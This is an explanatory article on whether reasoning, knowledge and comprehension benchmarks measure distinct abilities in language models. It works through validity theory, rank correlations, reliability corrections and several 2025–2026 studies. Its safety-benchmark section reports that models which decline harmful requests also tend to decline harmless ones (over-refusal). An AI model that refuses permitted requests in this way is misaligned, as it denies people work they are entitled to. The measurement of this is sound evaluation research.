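# Why reasoning, knowledge and comprehension benchmarks rank AI models alike, and what that means for measuring distinct abilities

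## Benchmarks, the abilities they name, and how two rankings are compared

Large language models learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, which enables them to answer questions, solve problems and write software. Developers, researchers and regulators compare them mainly by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Most benchmarks are named after an ability, such as reasoning, knowledge or reading comprehension. Yet the models that come first on one benchmark tend to come first on the others too, which raises the question of whether the names refer to different abilities. A claim that a new model "reasons better" than an old one may mean only that it does better on tests in general.

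There are three possible explanations for why benchmarks rank models alike. Models may differ mainly in one general ability that every benchmark draws on. The benchmarks may be so similar in format and scoring that they would rank models alike whatever they tested. Or the abilities may be separate but rise together, because larger and newer models improve at nearly everything. Telling these explanations apart takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic, most of which psychologists had already developed for tests of people.

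### From a score to an ability

The scoring rule is part of a benchmark's definition because the same answers can earn different scores under different rules. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, classifies GSM8K as a test of reasoning, MMLU as a test of knowledge and NarrativeQA as a test of comprehension. The three sample items that follow are invented, one in the style of each benchmark.

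GSM8K consists of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. An item might read: "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 45 rolls. How many are left?" The model writes out its working, and the scoring program checks only whether the last number is 27.

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects. An item might read: "Which organ produces insulin? (A) liver, (B) pancreas, (C) spleen, (D) kidney." A model earns the point by choosing B.

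In NarrativeQA, the model answers questions about a story. Suppose Ines tells her brother she has been at home all afternoon, then pushes a wet umbrella behind the door. The question is why she hides the umbrella, and the reference answer is "so that her brother will not know she went out". The scoring program counts the words that the model's answer shares with the reference. The answer "to conceal that she had left the house" is correct, but it gets roughly 0.2 out of 1 because it shares few words with the reference.

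Scoring went wrong more badly in bAbI, another benchmark that Desai and colleagues ran. The instruction was to reply with a single word, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 items was a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the instruction could not get these items right, and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52. The researchers left bAbI out of their analysis.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. Social scientists would call mathematical reasoning a construct, a theoretical quantity that cannot be measured directly the way height can. A score is only an indicator of it, so a claim about the ability requires an inference, which people often skip. The model may have seen the test items during training,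 the answer key may contain mistakes, and small changes, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, can shift the score a good deal. Users care less about a model's score on any particular mathematics benchmark than about whether it can do mathematics, because they want it to file taxes or teach children.

We can't tell ability from accident using a single benchmark. Checking how scores correlate across several benchmarks may help, because a badly worded question in one test has no counterpart in the next.

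### Two kinds of validity, and a table that tests both

If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Such agreement between tests of the same construct is evidence of convergent validity, but it is not enough to show that the tests measure that construct. Kearns gives a hypothetical example using MATH and FrontierMath, two sets of mathematics problems. Suppose scores on MATH tracked scores on FrontierMath no better than they tracked scores on a quiz about geography or history. The two mathematics benchmarks would still agree, but nothing would justify calling what they share "mathematical". Discriminant validity requires further evidence that tests of different constructs agree less than tests of the same construct.

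The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) set out both requirements in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* and stressed the second. They argued that a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests it was meant to differ from. "One cannot define without implying distinctions", they wrote, so anyone who proposes a new construct must give some evidence that those distinctions exist.

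They also saw that a test never measures a trait alone, because it always relies on a method, such as questions on paper, ratings by classmates or a rat's time on an activity wheel. People, rats and models differ in how they respond to the method as well as in the trait. When two tests agree because they share a format, a scoring rule or a source rather than a construct, the agreement is a method effect. Separating it from real agreement requires at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. The table of correlations among all those tests is the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

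A toy example with made-up numbers has two abilities (reasoning and knowledge) and two formats (multiple choice and free response). Each ability is tested in each format, which gives four tests and six pairs of tests. A correlation of 1 means that two tests rank the models identically, and 0 means that the ranking on one doesn't help predict the ranking on the other.

| Pair of tests | What the pair shares | Distinct abilities | Method effect | No separation |
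|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice / reasoning, free response | ability | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Knowledge, multiple choice / knowledge, free response | ability | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning, multiple choice / knowledge, multiple choice | format | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning, free response / knowledge, free response | format | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning, multiple choice / knowledge, free response | neither | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
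| Reasoning, free response / knowledge, multiple choice | neither | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Where the abilities are distinct, the two reasoning tests correlate at 0.80 despite their different formats, and a shared format barely raises the correlation (from 0.40 to 0.45). In the method-effect column, the multiple-choice reasoning test correlates far more strongly with the multiple-choice knowledge test than with the other reasoning test, because the two share a format. Someone who had only the two multiple-choice tests would see a correlation of 0.80 and might well conclude that reasoning and knowledge are nearly the same ability. In the last column, convergence looks excellent but discrimination is nil, and one cannot tell from the table whether the cause is a single underlying ability or some other feature that all four tests share.

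Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for such a matrix. Correlations between different measures of the same trait should be well above zero. These correlations should exceed those between tests that share neither trait nor method, a minimal requirement that published tests often failed to meet. They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which is much harder to achieve. Finally, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern across methods, a requirement that is meaningful only with three or more traits.

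Few of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected met all four criteria. One of them closely resembles the toy case. It compares tests of mechanical and electrical facts, each with verbal and pictorial items. Scores on the same subject in different formats correlated at 0.61 for mechanical facts and 0.51 for electrical facts. Scores on different subjects in the same format correlated at 0.63 and 0.64. When both subject and format differed, the correlations were still 0.49 and 0.45. So sharing a format raised the correlations slightly more than sharing a subject did, and something common to all four tests contributed more than either.

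Campbell and Fiske's classic case of failed discrimination is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its parts correlated with one another at 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31. They correlated at 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of an ordinary mental-alertness test that differed from them in both name and kind of task, so there was no reason to believe that social intelligence was a separate dimension. Campbell and Fiske then regrouped the same tests, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and social or abstract content as the method. Two of the three new traits, comprehension and vocabulary, showed some validity of their own. What counts as a trait and what counts as a method therefore depends on what the tester wants to measure. The same is true for language models. One benchmark designer may regard the need to handle a very long document as a nuisance of format, while another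 may want to measure that ability.

Existing AI benchmarks do not pair every ability with every format, because nobody designed them to vary the two independently. Desai and colleagues therefore compare the average correlation among benchmarks that share a label to the average correlation between benchmarks with different labels.

### Comparing two rankings

Scores on two benchmarks are rarely on the same scale. One may run from 85 to 97 per cent across the models tested and another from 10 to 60. Researchers therefore often compare the rankings of the models instead of their scores. A rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how similar two rankings are. It stays the same if either scale is stretched, as long as the models stay in the same order. Two versions are in common use, and they can give very different values for the same data.

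| Model | Reasoning score | Rank | Knowledge score | Rank | Difference in rank (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91 | 1 | 78 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 84 | 2 | 88 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 77 | 3 | 83 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 62 | 4 | 70 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 40 | 5 | 55 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rho uses d, the difference between a model's two ranks. With n models and no ties, rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)). Here n is 5 and the sum of d² is 6, so rho = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

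Kendall's tau compares models in pairs, and five models make ten pairs. The two benchmarks agree on which model is better in eight of these pairs and disagree in two (A with B, and A with C). Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total, which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. If the knowledge benchmark had instead swapped A with B and D with E, two pairs would still disagree and tau would still be 0.60. Rho would rise to 0.80, because it squares each model's change in rank, which gives large changes more weight, and no model would have moved more than one place.

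Tau has the plainer meaning. If p is the share of pairs in the same order, the share in opposite order is 1 − p, and tau = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so p = (1 + tau)/2. The formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* is equivalent. A tau of 0.60 means that 80 per cent of pairs keep their order, and a tau of zero means that half do, as expected by chance. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a tau of 0.85 between DROP, a set of questions that require reasoning over a paragraph, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier models scored below the average human. For two of the tested models picked at random, the chance that both benchmarks rank the same one higher is therefore 92.5 per cent.

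Some studies report rho, some tau, and some the ordinary Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line. To compare them one needs a conversion, and for normally distributed scores an exact one exists. Let c be the Pearson correlation. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau in Normal and Contaminated Normal*, give the expected tau as (2/π) arcsin(c) and the large-sample rho as (6/π) arcsin(c/2). Eliminating c leaves

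rho = (6/π) arcsin( ½ sin(π × tau / 2) ).

| Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order | Spearman's rho | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 65% | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.70 | 85% | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 0.85 | 92.5% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A tau of 0.50 and a rho of 0.69 thus describe the same degree of agreement, and a reader who sets one study's tau beside another's rho will find a disagreement that is not there. The conversion does lean on normality. Without that assumption, as Xu and colleagues show, a tau of 0.50 in a large sample is compatible with any rho from 0.25 to 0.875. Benchmark scores have a floor and a ceiling and often bunch near one of them, so the converted figures are good for orientation and not for fine comparison. (In the five-model example the formula would predict a rho of 0.80 from the tau of 0.60, and the true value was 0.70.)

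Two benchmarks can also correlate highly by chance when few models are compared. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 14 of those give a tau of 0.60 or more against any fixed ranking, so two unrelated benchmarks would agree at least that well about 12 per cent of the time. With fifty models, chance gives tau a standard deviation of only about 0.10. But that calculation assumes the models are unrelated, and several sizes of one company's model are closely related. Desai and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole model families when they compute their margins of error.

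### What noise does to agreement

A benchmark with different items of the same kind would rank the models a little differently. The reliability of a test is the correlation one would expect between two such versions, or, what comes to the same, the share of the variation in scores that is not error. Error lowers the correlation between any two tests, for a simple reason. Random errors in one test have nothing to do with errors in the other, so they add nothing to what the scores have in common, but they do add to the spread of each. Since a correlation is the common variation divided by the two spreads, it shrinks by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. To undo the shrinkage one divides:

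corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

If the observed correlation is 0.70 and the reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.80, the divisor is √0.72, or 0.85, and the corrected correlation is 0.82. The psychologist Charles Spearman published this correction in 1904, as Traub recounts in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*.

Researchers usually estimate a test's reliability by splitting its items into random halves, correlating the scores on the two halves, and adjusting the result upwards because each half is half as long as the test. If the halves correlate at r, the adjusted figure is 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.80 implies a reliability of 0.89 for the whole test.

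Correcting for unreliability changes how the mechanical and electrical tests compare. The mechanical tests had reliabilities of 0.89 in verbal form and 0.82 in pictorial form, while the electrical tests had reliabilities of 0.71 and 0.67. The correction raises the agreement between the two formats from 0.61 to 0.71 for mechanical facts and from 0.51 to 0.74 for electrical facts. Electrical knowledge had seemed less coherent than mechanical knowledge only because its tests were noisier. Agreement rises to 0.79 and 0.86 for tests that share only a format, and to 0.63 and 0.59 for tests that share neither subject nor format, so tests that share only a format still agree more than tests that share only a subject.

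Noise makes tests look more different than they are. A poorly made knowledge benchmark with few items will correlate weakly with a reasoning benchmark, and that weak correlation can be mistaken for evidence that the two measure distinct abilities (discriminant validity).

How much this matters depends on which models one compares. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, a model that gets 80 per cent right has a sampling error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 0.98 and the correction changes almost nothing. Among a leading group whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, reliability on the same items falls to about 0.71. Campbell and Fiske warned that a sample with a restricted range lowers both reliabilities and correlations. Low agreement between benchmarks on the top few models is therefore weak evidence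 that those models have different strengths.

The same arithmetic can also rule out noise as the explanation for a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) examines which answers models change when irrelevant text precedes a question. The measurements on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, were reliable enough that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have appeared as 0.22 or more. The observed correlations were near zero, so the models really did differ in which answers they changed.

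Corrected correlations need to be interpreted with care. Johnson (1950) pointed out that the split-half method counts anything peculiar to one half of a test as error, even though such peculiarities do not lower the test's correlation with other tests. The estimated reliability is then too low and the corrected correlation too high. Corrected correlations can exceed 1, and Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, advises reporting these as 1.0. The estimate of reliability can matter as much as the data. In one task in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), a corrected Spearman correlation is 0.61 with the adjustment for half-length and 0.78 without it. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) notes that both the correction and the half-length adjustment are only approximate for rank correlations.

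### The general factor and the first principal component

Ten benchmarks give 45 pairwise correlations, which researchers usually want to summarize. Psychologists call a set of test correlations a positive manifold when every pair of tests correlates positively. The basic factor model explains this pattern by supposing that a few unobserved factors underlie the scores. In Kearns's notation, the model is x = Lf + e, where x is the list of one AI model's scores, f is the list of its standings on the factors, L is a table of loadings that show how strongly each test depends on each factor, and e is whatever is peculiar to each test, including error. In this model, the two kinds of validity mean that two tests of the same construct should load on the same factor and a test of something else should load on it less.

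If one factor is enough, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests that each load at 0.85 correlate at 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. The general factor is the single dimension that best accounts for what all the tests share. The term describes a statistical pattern and doesn't explain what causes it.

Many studies of language models use principal component analysis instead. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. It resembles the general factor, but the method has no term e to separate out what is specific to one benchmark, such as an odd output format. That variance gets mixed into the components, so the first component's share of the variance somewhat overestimates what the tests have in common.

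How large a share should one expect? Take k tests, rescale each so that its variance is 1, and let every pair correlate at r. The total variance is k. Since the tests are interchangeable and r is positive, the best weighted sum gives them all the same weight. The rule for principal components is that the squares of the weights add up to 1, so each weight is 1/√k. The plain sum of the scores has variance k + k(k − 1)r: one unit from each test, plus r from each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs. The weights divide that by k, which leaves 1 + (k − 1)r. As a share of the total,

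share of the first component = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If ten tests all correlate at 0.73, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.73)/10 = 0.757, or about 76 per cent, of the variance. The share would be 86.5 per cent for two tests and 73.3 per cent for a hundred. For k tests that all correlate at r, it equals r + (1 − r)/k, where r is the share a one-factor model would count as common and (1 − r)/k is test-specific variance that the component also includes.

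Real correlations are never all equal, but the formula still gives a minimum for the first component's share when r is replaced by the average correlation. If ten benchmarks correlate at 0.73 on average, the first component must explain at least about 76 per cent of the variance. Reporting that share as well as the average correlation therefore adds nothing to the case for a general ability. Any new information is in how the correlations differ, where some pairs of benchmarks agree more than the common dimension would predict.

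A dominant component is also not evidence for any one of the three explanations over the others. If ten unrelated skills each had their own benchmark, and every score correlated at 0.85 with model size and with nothing else, all pairs of benchmarks would correlate at 0.72 and the first component would account for 75 per cent of the variance. A shared ability or a shared format with loadings of 0.85 would produce exactly the same correlations.

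Campbell and Fiske met this problem in the mechanical and electrical tests. The psychologist Philip Vernon had estimated that a general factor accounted for 61 per cent of the systematic variance in those tests, the verbal or pictorial form for 21.5 per cent, and the subject for 11.5 per cent. The general factor might reflect real competence, from experience in industrial workshops or from some ability useful for both subjects, but it might equally reflect multiple-choice questions, machine-read answer sheets, and a knack for taking tests. Campbell and Fiske wrote that the factor "remains uninterpretable" until researchers bring in methods that differ more and traits that are more independent.

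## How closely reasoning, knowledge and comprehension benchmarks agree

Desai and colleagues ran their 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Among the reasoning, knowledge and comprehension benchmarks, those with the same label ranked the models no more alike, on average, than those with different labels. In other collections of scores, benchmarks with the same label agree modestly more than benchmarks with different labels, though a few collections contain benchmarks with the same label that hardly agree at all. The level of agreement depends heavily on which benchmarks are included and who chose the labels.

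### Which benchmarks, and who labelled them

The 43 models whose developers have published their sizes have between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The other ten include OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nineteen of the models have ten billion parameters or fewer. Such a wide spread of sizes tends to raise every correlation.

Desai and colleagues labelled the benchmarks using their makers' descriptions and HELM, a Stanford test suite that sorts its benchmarks by ability. Some labels are easy to accept, such as reasoning for GSM8K, whose makers say that it tests multi-step mathematical reasoning. Others are more doubtful. EntityMatching, which tests whether a model can tell if two database records describe the same thing, counts as reasoning because HELM classifies it that way. RAFT, a collection of text-classification tasks, counts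 as comprehension because an earlier factor analysis placed it in that category, although its makers mention "reasoning over long texts". MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, counts as knowledge, but its makers mention both professional knowledge and clinical decisions.

Other researchers have sorted the same benchmarks differently. In *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) file OpenBookQA under understanding and BoolQ under knowledge, while Desai and colleagues file OpenBookQA under knowledge and BoolQ under comprehension. *Benchmark^2* classifies DROP as general reasoning, but Zan and colleagues classify it as understanding. If experts can't agree on which ability a benchmark tests, one shouldn't expect scores to group neatly by label.

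Desai and colleagues dropped eight of the 56 benchmarks. Four of these (BoolQ, the film-review benchmark IMDB and two safety benchmarks) no longer separated the models, because the best model beat the median one by less than 5 per cent of the possible range. The other four, including bAbI, failed a comparison with HELM's published results, which covered fourteen of the benchmarks and three of the models. When a benchmark with free-text answers ranked those three models differently from HELM, the researchers concluded that it was measuring how well models followed the output format. On Dyck, a test of closing brackets, Llama 2 70B produced no answer that the program could score. Three models are very few for such a check, since two unrelated benchmarks would rank them in the same order one time in six. But the researchers also read the outputs, and the failures they describe are serious enough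 to justify leaving these benchmarks out.

Of the 48 benchmarks that remained, 31 test safety and 17 test capabilities.

| Label | Benchmarks kept | Pairs with this label |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GSM8K, MATH, LSAT, LegalSupport, HellaSwag, EntityMatching, DataImputation, Synthetic Reasoning | 28 |
| Knowledge | MMLU, MedQA, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, NaturalQuestions | 10 |
| Comprehension | NarrativeQA, RAFT | 1 |
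| Summarization | XSum, CNN/DailyMail | 1 |

Most of the benchmark pairs that share a label are reasoning pairs. Only one is a comprehension pair, so any statement about agreement within comprehension depends on a single correlation, between questions about stories and a set of classification tasks.

### Same label against different labels

Excluding summarization, Desai and colleagues found a difference of 0.00 between the mean Spearman correlation within capability labels and the mean across different labels. The difference was −0.01 for the 27 models released before October 2024 and 0.00 for the 26 released later, so the older and weaker models do not explain the result.

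Summarization was the exception, as its rankings differed from those on other capability benchmarks. The two summarization benchmarks, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, both use news articles, and they are the only ones of the 48 scored by counting the two-word sequences that a summary shares with a reference. It is therefore unclear whether their rankings differ because summarizing is a separate ability or because they are scored differently.

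Two features of the set-up probably made reasoning look less distinct than it is. First, the sample of MATH contained only 30 items. A model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and this noise lowers MATH's correlation with every other benchmark, including the other reasoning tests. Second, and more seriously, most models had little or no room to work through a problem. Multiple-choice prompts asked for only a letter and limited the output to five tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word), so most models had to give immediate answers to LSAT logic puzzles that a person would solve with a diagram on scrap paper. GSM8K allowed a few short sentences of working, but MATH asked for only the final answer. Models such as o1, which work through a problem before they reply, are a minority in the set. Reasoning tests given this way may be closer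 to knowledge tests than they are in ordinary use.

The average also covers very different pairs of benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH both test mathematics, while GSM8K and EntityMatching have little in common beyond the "reasoning" label. A mean difference of zero could reflect strong agreement among the mathematics tests, offset by weak agreement between other pairs under that label. The result counts against "reasoning" in HELM's broad sense, but it is much weaker evidence about narrower abilities.

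### One ability or two: the test on single answers

A benchmark score throws away the information about which items a model got right. Desai and colleagues used that information in a second test, on the 37 benchmarks whose items have a plain right-or-wrong score. It relies on item response theory, a family of models that predict each answer from the model's ability and the item's difficulty. In the version they chose, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

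P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 0.50. If ability is one unit higher, it is 0.73.

The test fits the answers to two benchmarks at a time in two ways, first with one ability per language model for both benchmarks and then with a separate ability for each. Suppose a model has an ability of 1 on a knowledge benchmark and −1 on a reasoning benchmark, and all the items have a difficulty of 0. With separate abilities, the model is predicted to get 73 per cent of the knowledge items right and 27 per cent of the reasoning items. A single ability would be near 0, which predicts about 50 per cent for both. If the reasoning items are harder for every model, the item difficulties account for this, and separate abilities don't help. They help only when some models are relatively better at one benchmark and other models at the other.

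More freedom always improves the fit to answers already seen, so the researchers compared the two fits on held-out answers. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a fit gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives the average gain in AUC from allowing separate abilities. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it wrongly declines harmless ones.

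| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate abilities | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and knowledge | 0.002 | 0.0019 to 0.0024 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 | 0.010 to 0.011 |
| Reasoning and reasoning | 0.016 | 0.015 to 0.018 |
| Over-refusal and over-refusal | 0.010 | 0.006 to 0.013 |
| Refusal and refusal | 0.021 | 0.021 to 0.022 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 | 0.060 to 0.064 |

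Desai and colleagues conclude that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks do not measure distinguishable concepts. The figures suggest, more specifically, that knowledge may be a coherent ability but reasoning is not. Treating two tests as measures of separate abilities helps more when one tests reasoning and the other knowledge than when both test knowledge, as one would expect if knowledge were a coherent ability. But two reasoning tests differ from each other more than a reasoning test differs from a knowledge test. The coherence of knowledge is also open to doubt, because all four knowledge benchmarks in this analysis are multiple-choice, while the reasoning benchmarks vary in format.

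Refusal and over-refusal scores correlate at −0.42, so models that reliably decline harmful requests tend to decline harmless ones too. A single ability cannot represent both tests, because they tend to rank models in opposite orders, yet fitting separate abilities raises the AUC by only 0.062. Much of the AUC presumably comes from estimating how hard each item is, which both fits do equally well. Compared with 0.062, the gain of 0.011 is small but not zero.

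The two methods sometimes disagree about individual pairs of benchmarks. EntityMatching and the bias benchmark CALM rank the models fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.57, but the gain from separate abilities is 0.063, as large as for refusal and over-refusal. Two models can reach similar totals in different ways, and Desai and colleagues treat neither method as decisive for a single pair of benchmarks.

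### Safety benchmarks as a contrast

The same models were also tested on safety benchmarks under the same procedure, and those benchmarks agree much less, so the procedure does not by itself make benchmarks agree. Within refusal, safety detection and bias, correlations between benchmarks with the same label vary widely and are often zero or negative. Averaged over labels, same-label agreement is 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety, and the gap is wider among the newer models (0.38) than among the older ones (0.21). On single answers, allowing for separate abilities gains 0.032 for two safety benchmarks with the same label and 0.012 for two capability benchmarks. Weak agreement need not mean that the benchmarks are poorly built, since a label such as "bias" may cover several largely unrelated things.

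Scores on a safety benchmark can also rise with a capability such as reasoning. BBQ consists of questions about social situations that invite a stereotyped answer. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The text gives no answer, so the correct option is that the question cannot be answered. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23), although bias benchmarks correlate only weakly with one another. This matters in practice because, of the bias benchmarks in the study, BBQ accuracy was the only one that OpenAI used for its release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and that Anthropic used for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.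 A higher score may show that a model has become better at noticing what a passage leaves unstated, with no change in its prejudices.

The same comparison can support a benchmark's label when the benchmark measures a distinct construct. OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, correlates far more strongly with the other over-refusal tests than with benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. The difference in correlation is between 0.52 and 0.62.

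### Epoch AI's correlations, and what they mean for pairs of models

The research group Epoch AI, which collects benchmark results for leading models, calculated the Spearman correlation for every pair in a selection of benchmarks. It sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

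The page with the full analysis gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, while a shorter post by Epoch AI gives 15. One passage on the page also swaps the two medians, which would mean that benchmarks from different categories agree more than those from the same category. This is almost certainly a slip, because the rest of the page and the shorter post both give the higher median for benchmarks within the same category.

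The individual correlations are less reliable than the medians. Every pair of benchmarks in the selection shares at least five models, but some pairs share few more, so their results may agree by chance. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks whose results span many years correlate highly because models released years apart differ on almost any task. It has no separate category for knowledge or comprehension, so the figures are better evidence about benchmark labels in general than about reasoning, knowledge and comprehension.

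Correlations of this size show substantial agreement, but not enough to say that benchmarks rank models "almost identically". Assuming normally distributed scores, the rho of 0.68 between categories corresponds to a tau of 0.49, which means that about 75 per cent of pairs of models keep their order from one benchmark to the other. The rho of 0.79 within a category corresponds to a tau of 0.59, or about 80 per cent of pairs. Among ten models, which form 45 pairs, about 11 pairs would change order between benchmarks from different categories and about 9 between benchmarks from the same category, compared with 22 or 23 if the benchmarks were unrelated.

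Models that swap places between two benchmarks mostly have similar scores. Suppose the benchmarks have a Pearson correlation of c, and two models differ by d standard deviations on the first. Their expected difference on the second is c × d standard deviations, and the actual difference varies around it with a standard deviation of √(2(1 − c²)). The chance that they keep their order is therefore Φ(c × d / √(2(1 − c²))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

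| Gap on the first benchmark | Order kept at rho 0.68 | Order kept at rho 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 standard deviations | 57% | 59% |
| 1 standard deviation | 75% | 83% |
| 2 standard deviations | 92% | 97% |

Two models that score far apart on one benchmark will nearly always rank in the same order on another. When two models have similar scores, as the models people want to compare usually do, a second benchmark ranks them in the same order only slightly more than half the time, even if both benchmarks are in the same category.

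### High agreement and equal agreement

How strongly benchmarks agree overall is a separate question from whether benchmarks with the same label agree more than benchmarks with different labels. If every pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.30, agreement would be low and the labels would make no difference. If reasoning tests correlated at 0.95 with one another and at 0.85 with knowledge tests, agreement would be very high, but the labels would still mark a real distinction.

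Only the second claim bears on whether "reasoning" is a separate ability, and the evidence for it is less consistent. Desai and colleagues find no difference, while Epoch AI finds a difference of 0.11. The results likely differ partly because mathematics and coding are narrower categories than reasoning as HELM uses the term, and partly because the two groups tested different models on different benchmarks, which also makes their figures hard to compare directly. In either case, the difference is small compared with the correlations themselves.

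Models may be able to reason even if benchmarks fail to distinguish reasoning from other abilities. Kearns points out that a model may recognizably solve mathematical problems without any evidence that mathematical reasoning is a separate capability.

### Benchmarks with the same label that disagree

Zan and colleagues compiled scores for more than 80 models on 37 benchmarks, which they sorted by human ability and sub-ability. Their main analysis covers 52 models with fewer than ten billion parameters, because rankings across a wider range would mostly reflect model size. They converted each Spearman correlation into a distance, √(2(1 − rho)), which is 0 for identical rankings and about 1.41 for unrelated ones, then used a clustering algorithm to group the closest benchmarks. The last column below shows their correlations after conversion, assuming, as before, that scores are normally distributed.

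| Pair of benchmarks | Shared label | Spearman's rho | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA / RACE | understanding | 0.88 | 85% |
| MATH / GSM8K | mathematical reasoning | 0.855 | 83% |
| HumanEval / MBPP | coding | 0.78 | 79% |
| Flores / TyDiQA | multilingual | 0.26 | 59% |
| SIQA / HellaSwag | commonsense reasoning | 0.20 | 57% |
| SIQA / PIQA | commonsense reasoning | 0.058 | 52% |

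SIQA is about how people are likely to behave in a social situation, while PIQA is about the sensible way to do a practical task. Both are called commonsense reasoning benchmarks, but a model's rank on one barely predicts its rank on the other. Knowledge benchmarks also split, with NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA in one cluster and CommonsenseQA and BoolQ in another. Three summarization benchmarks each fall in a different cluster.

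The narrow range of model sizes lowers correlations in general, but it can't explain this result, because MATH and GSM8K correlate at 0.855 within the same range. Random error is also an unlikely explanation. For error alone to reduce a true correlation of 0.70 to 0.20, the product of the two tests' reliabilities would have to be (0.20/0.70)², or 0.08, so at least one test would have a reliability below 0.3 and be of little use. Differences in how the compiled scores were obtained could have contributed, but the simplest explanation is that "commonsense reasoning" covers at least two kinds of task on which small models have different strengths. This is evidence that the label groups together narrower abilities rather than naming a single broad one.

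Zan and colleagues also report that benchmarks converge as models grow. The largest cluster contains 24 benchmarks for the models below 10 billion parameters and 34 for a group of 30 models between 10 and 20 billion. But they say the second analysis used 52 benchmarks, although the whole study has only 37. If 52 is correct, the largest cluster holds about 65 per cent of the benchmarks in both groups, and there is no convergence. If 52 is a misprint for 37, the share rises from 65 to 92 per cent, which would support the claim.

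Strong agreement within narrow subjects also appears in *Benchmark^2*. AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, has a tau of about 0.62 to 0.71 with other mathematics benchmarks, which the study calls moderate. That is roughly equivalent to a Spearman correlation of 0.81 to 0.89, above Epoch AI's median within categories. Benchmarks can also agree this closely without sharing a narrow subject. In the same study, IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, and EQ-Bench, which tests how well it understands emotions, have a tau of 0.80.

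Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) also found disagreement, using *BenchBrowser*, a tool that takes a description of a purpose, such as "solving puzzles", and retrieves matching items from more than 20 benchmark suites. To test whether benchmarks for the same purpose agree, they chose purposes that already had a dedicated benchmark. For each purpose, they ranked eight models on the dedicated benchmark and again on the retrieved items, then calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings. Small sets of items give unstable rankings, so they also drew equally small samples from the dedicated benchmark and measured how well these reproduced its full ranking. Any loss of agreement beyond that seen in these samples had to come from the content of the retrieved items.

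The loss was small for some purposes, but for others the order of the models partly reversed. On questions about Hinduism, models near the top of a dedicated multiple-choice test ranked near the bottom on items from HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of a text. Diddee and colleagues attribute such reversals to a different format or scoring rule, a different definition of the skill, or a shift from recalling a concept to applying it.

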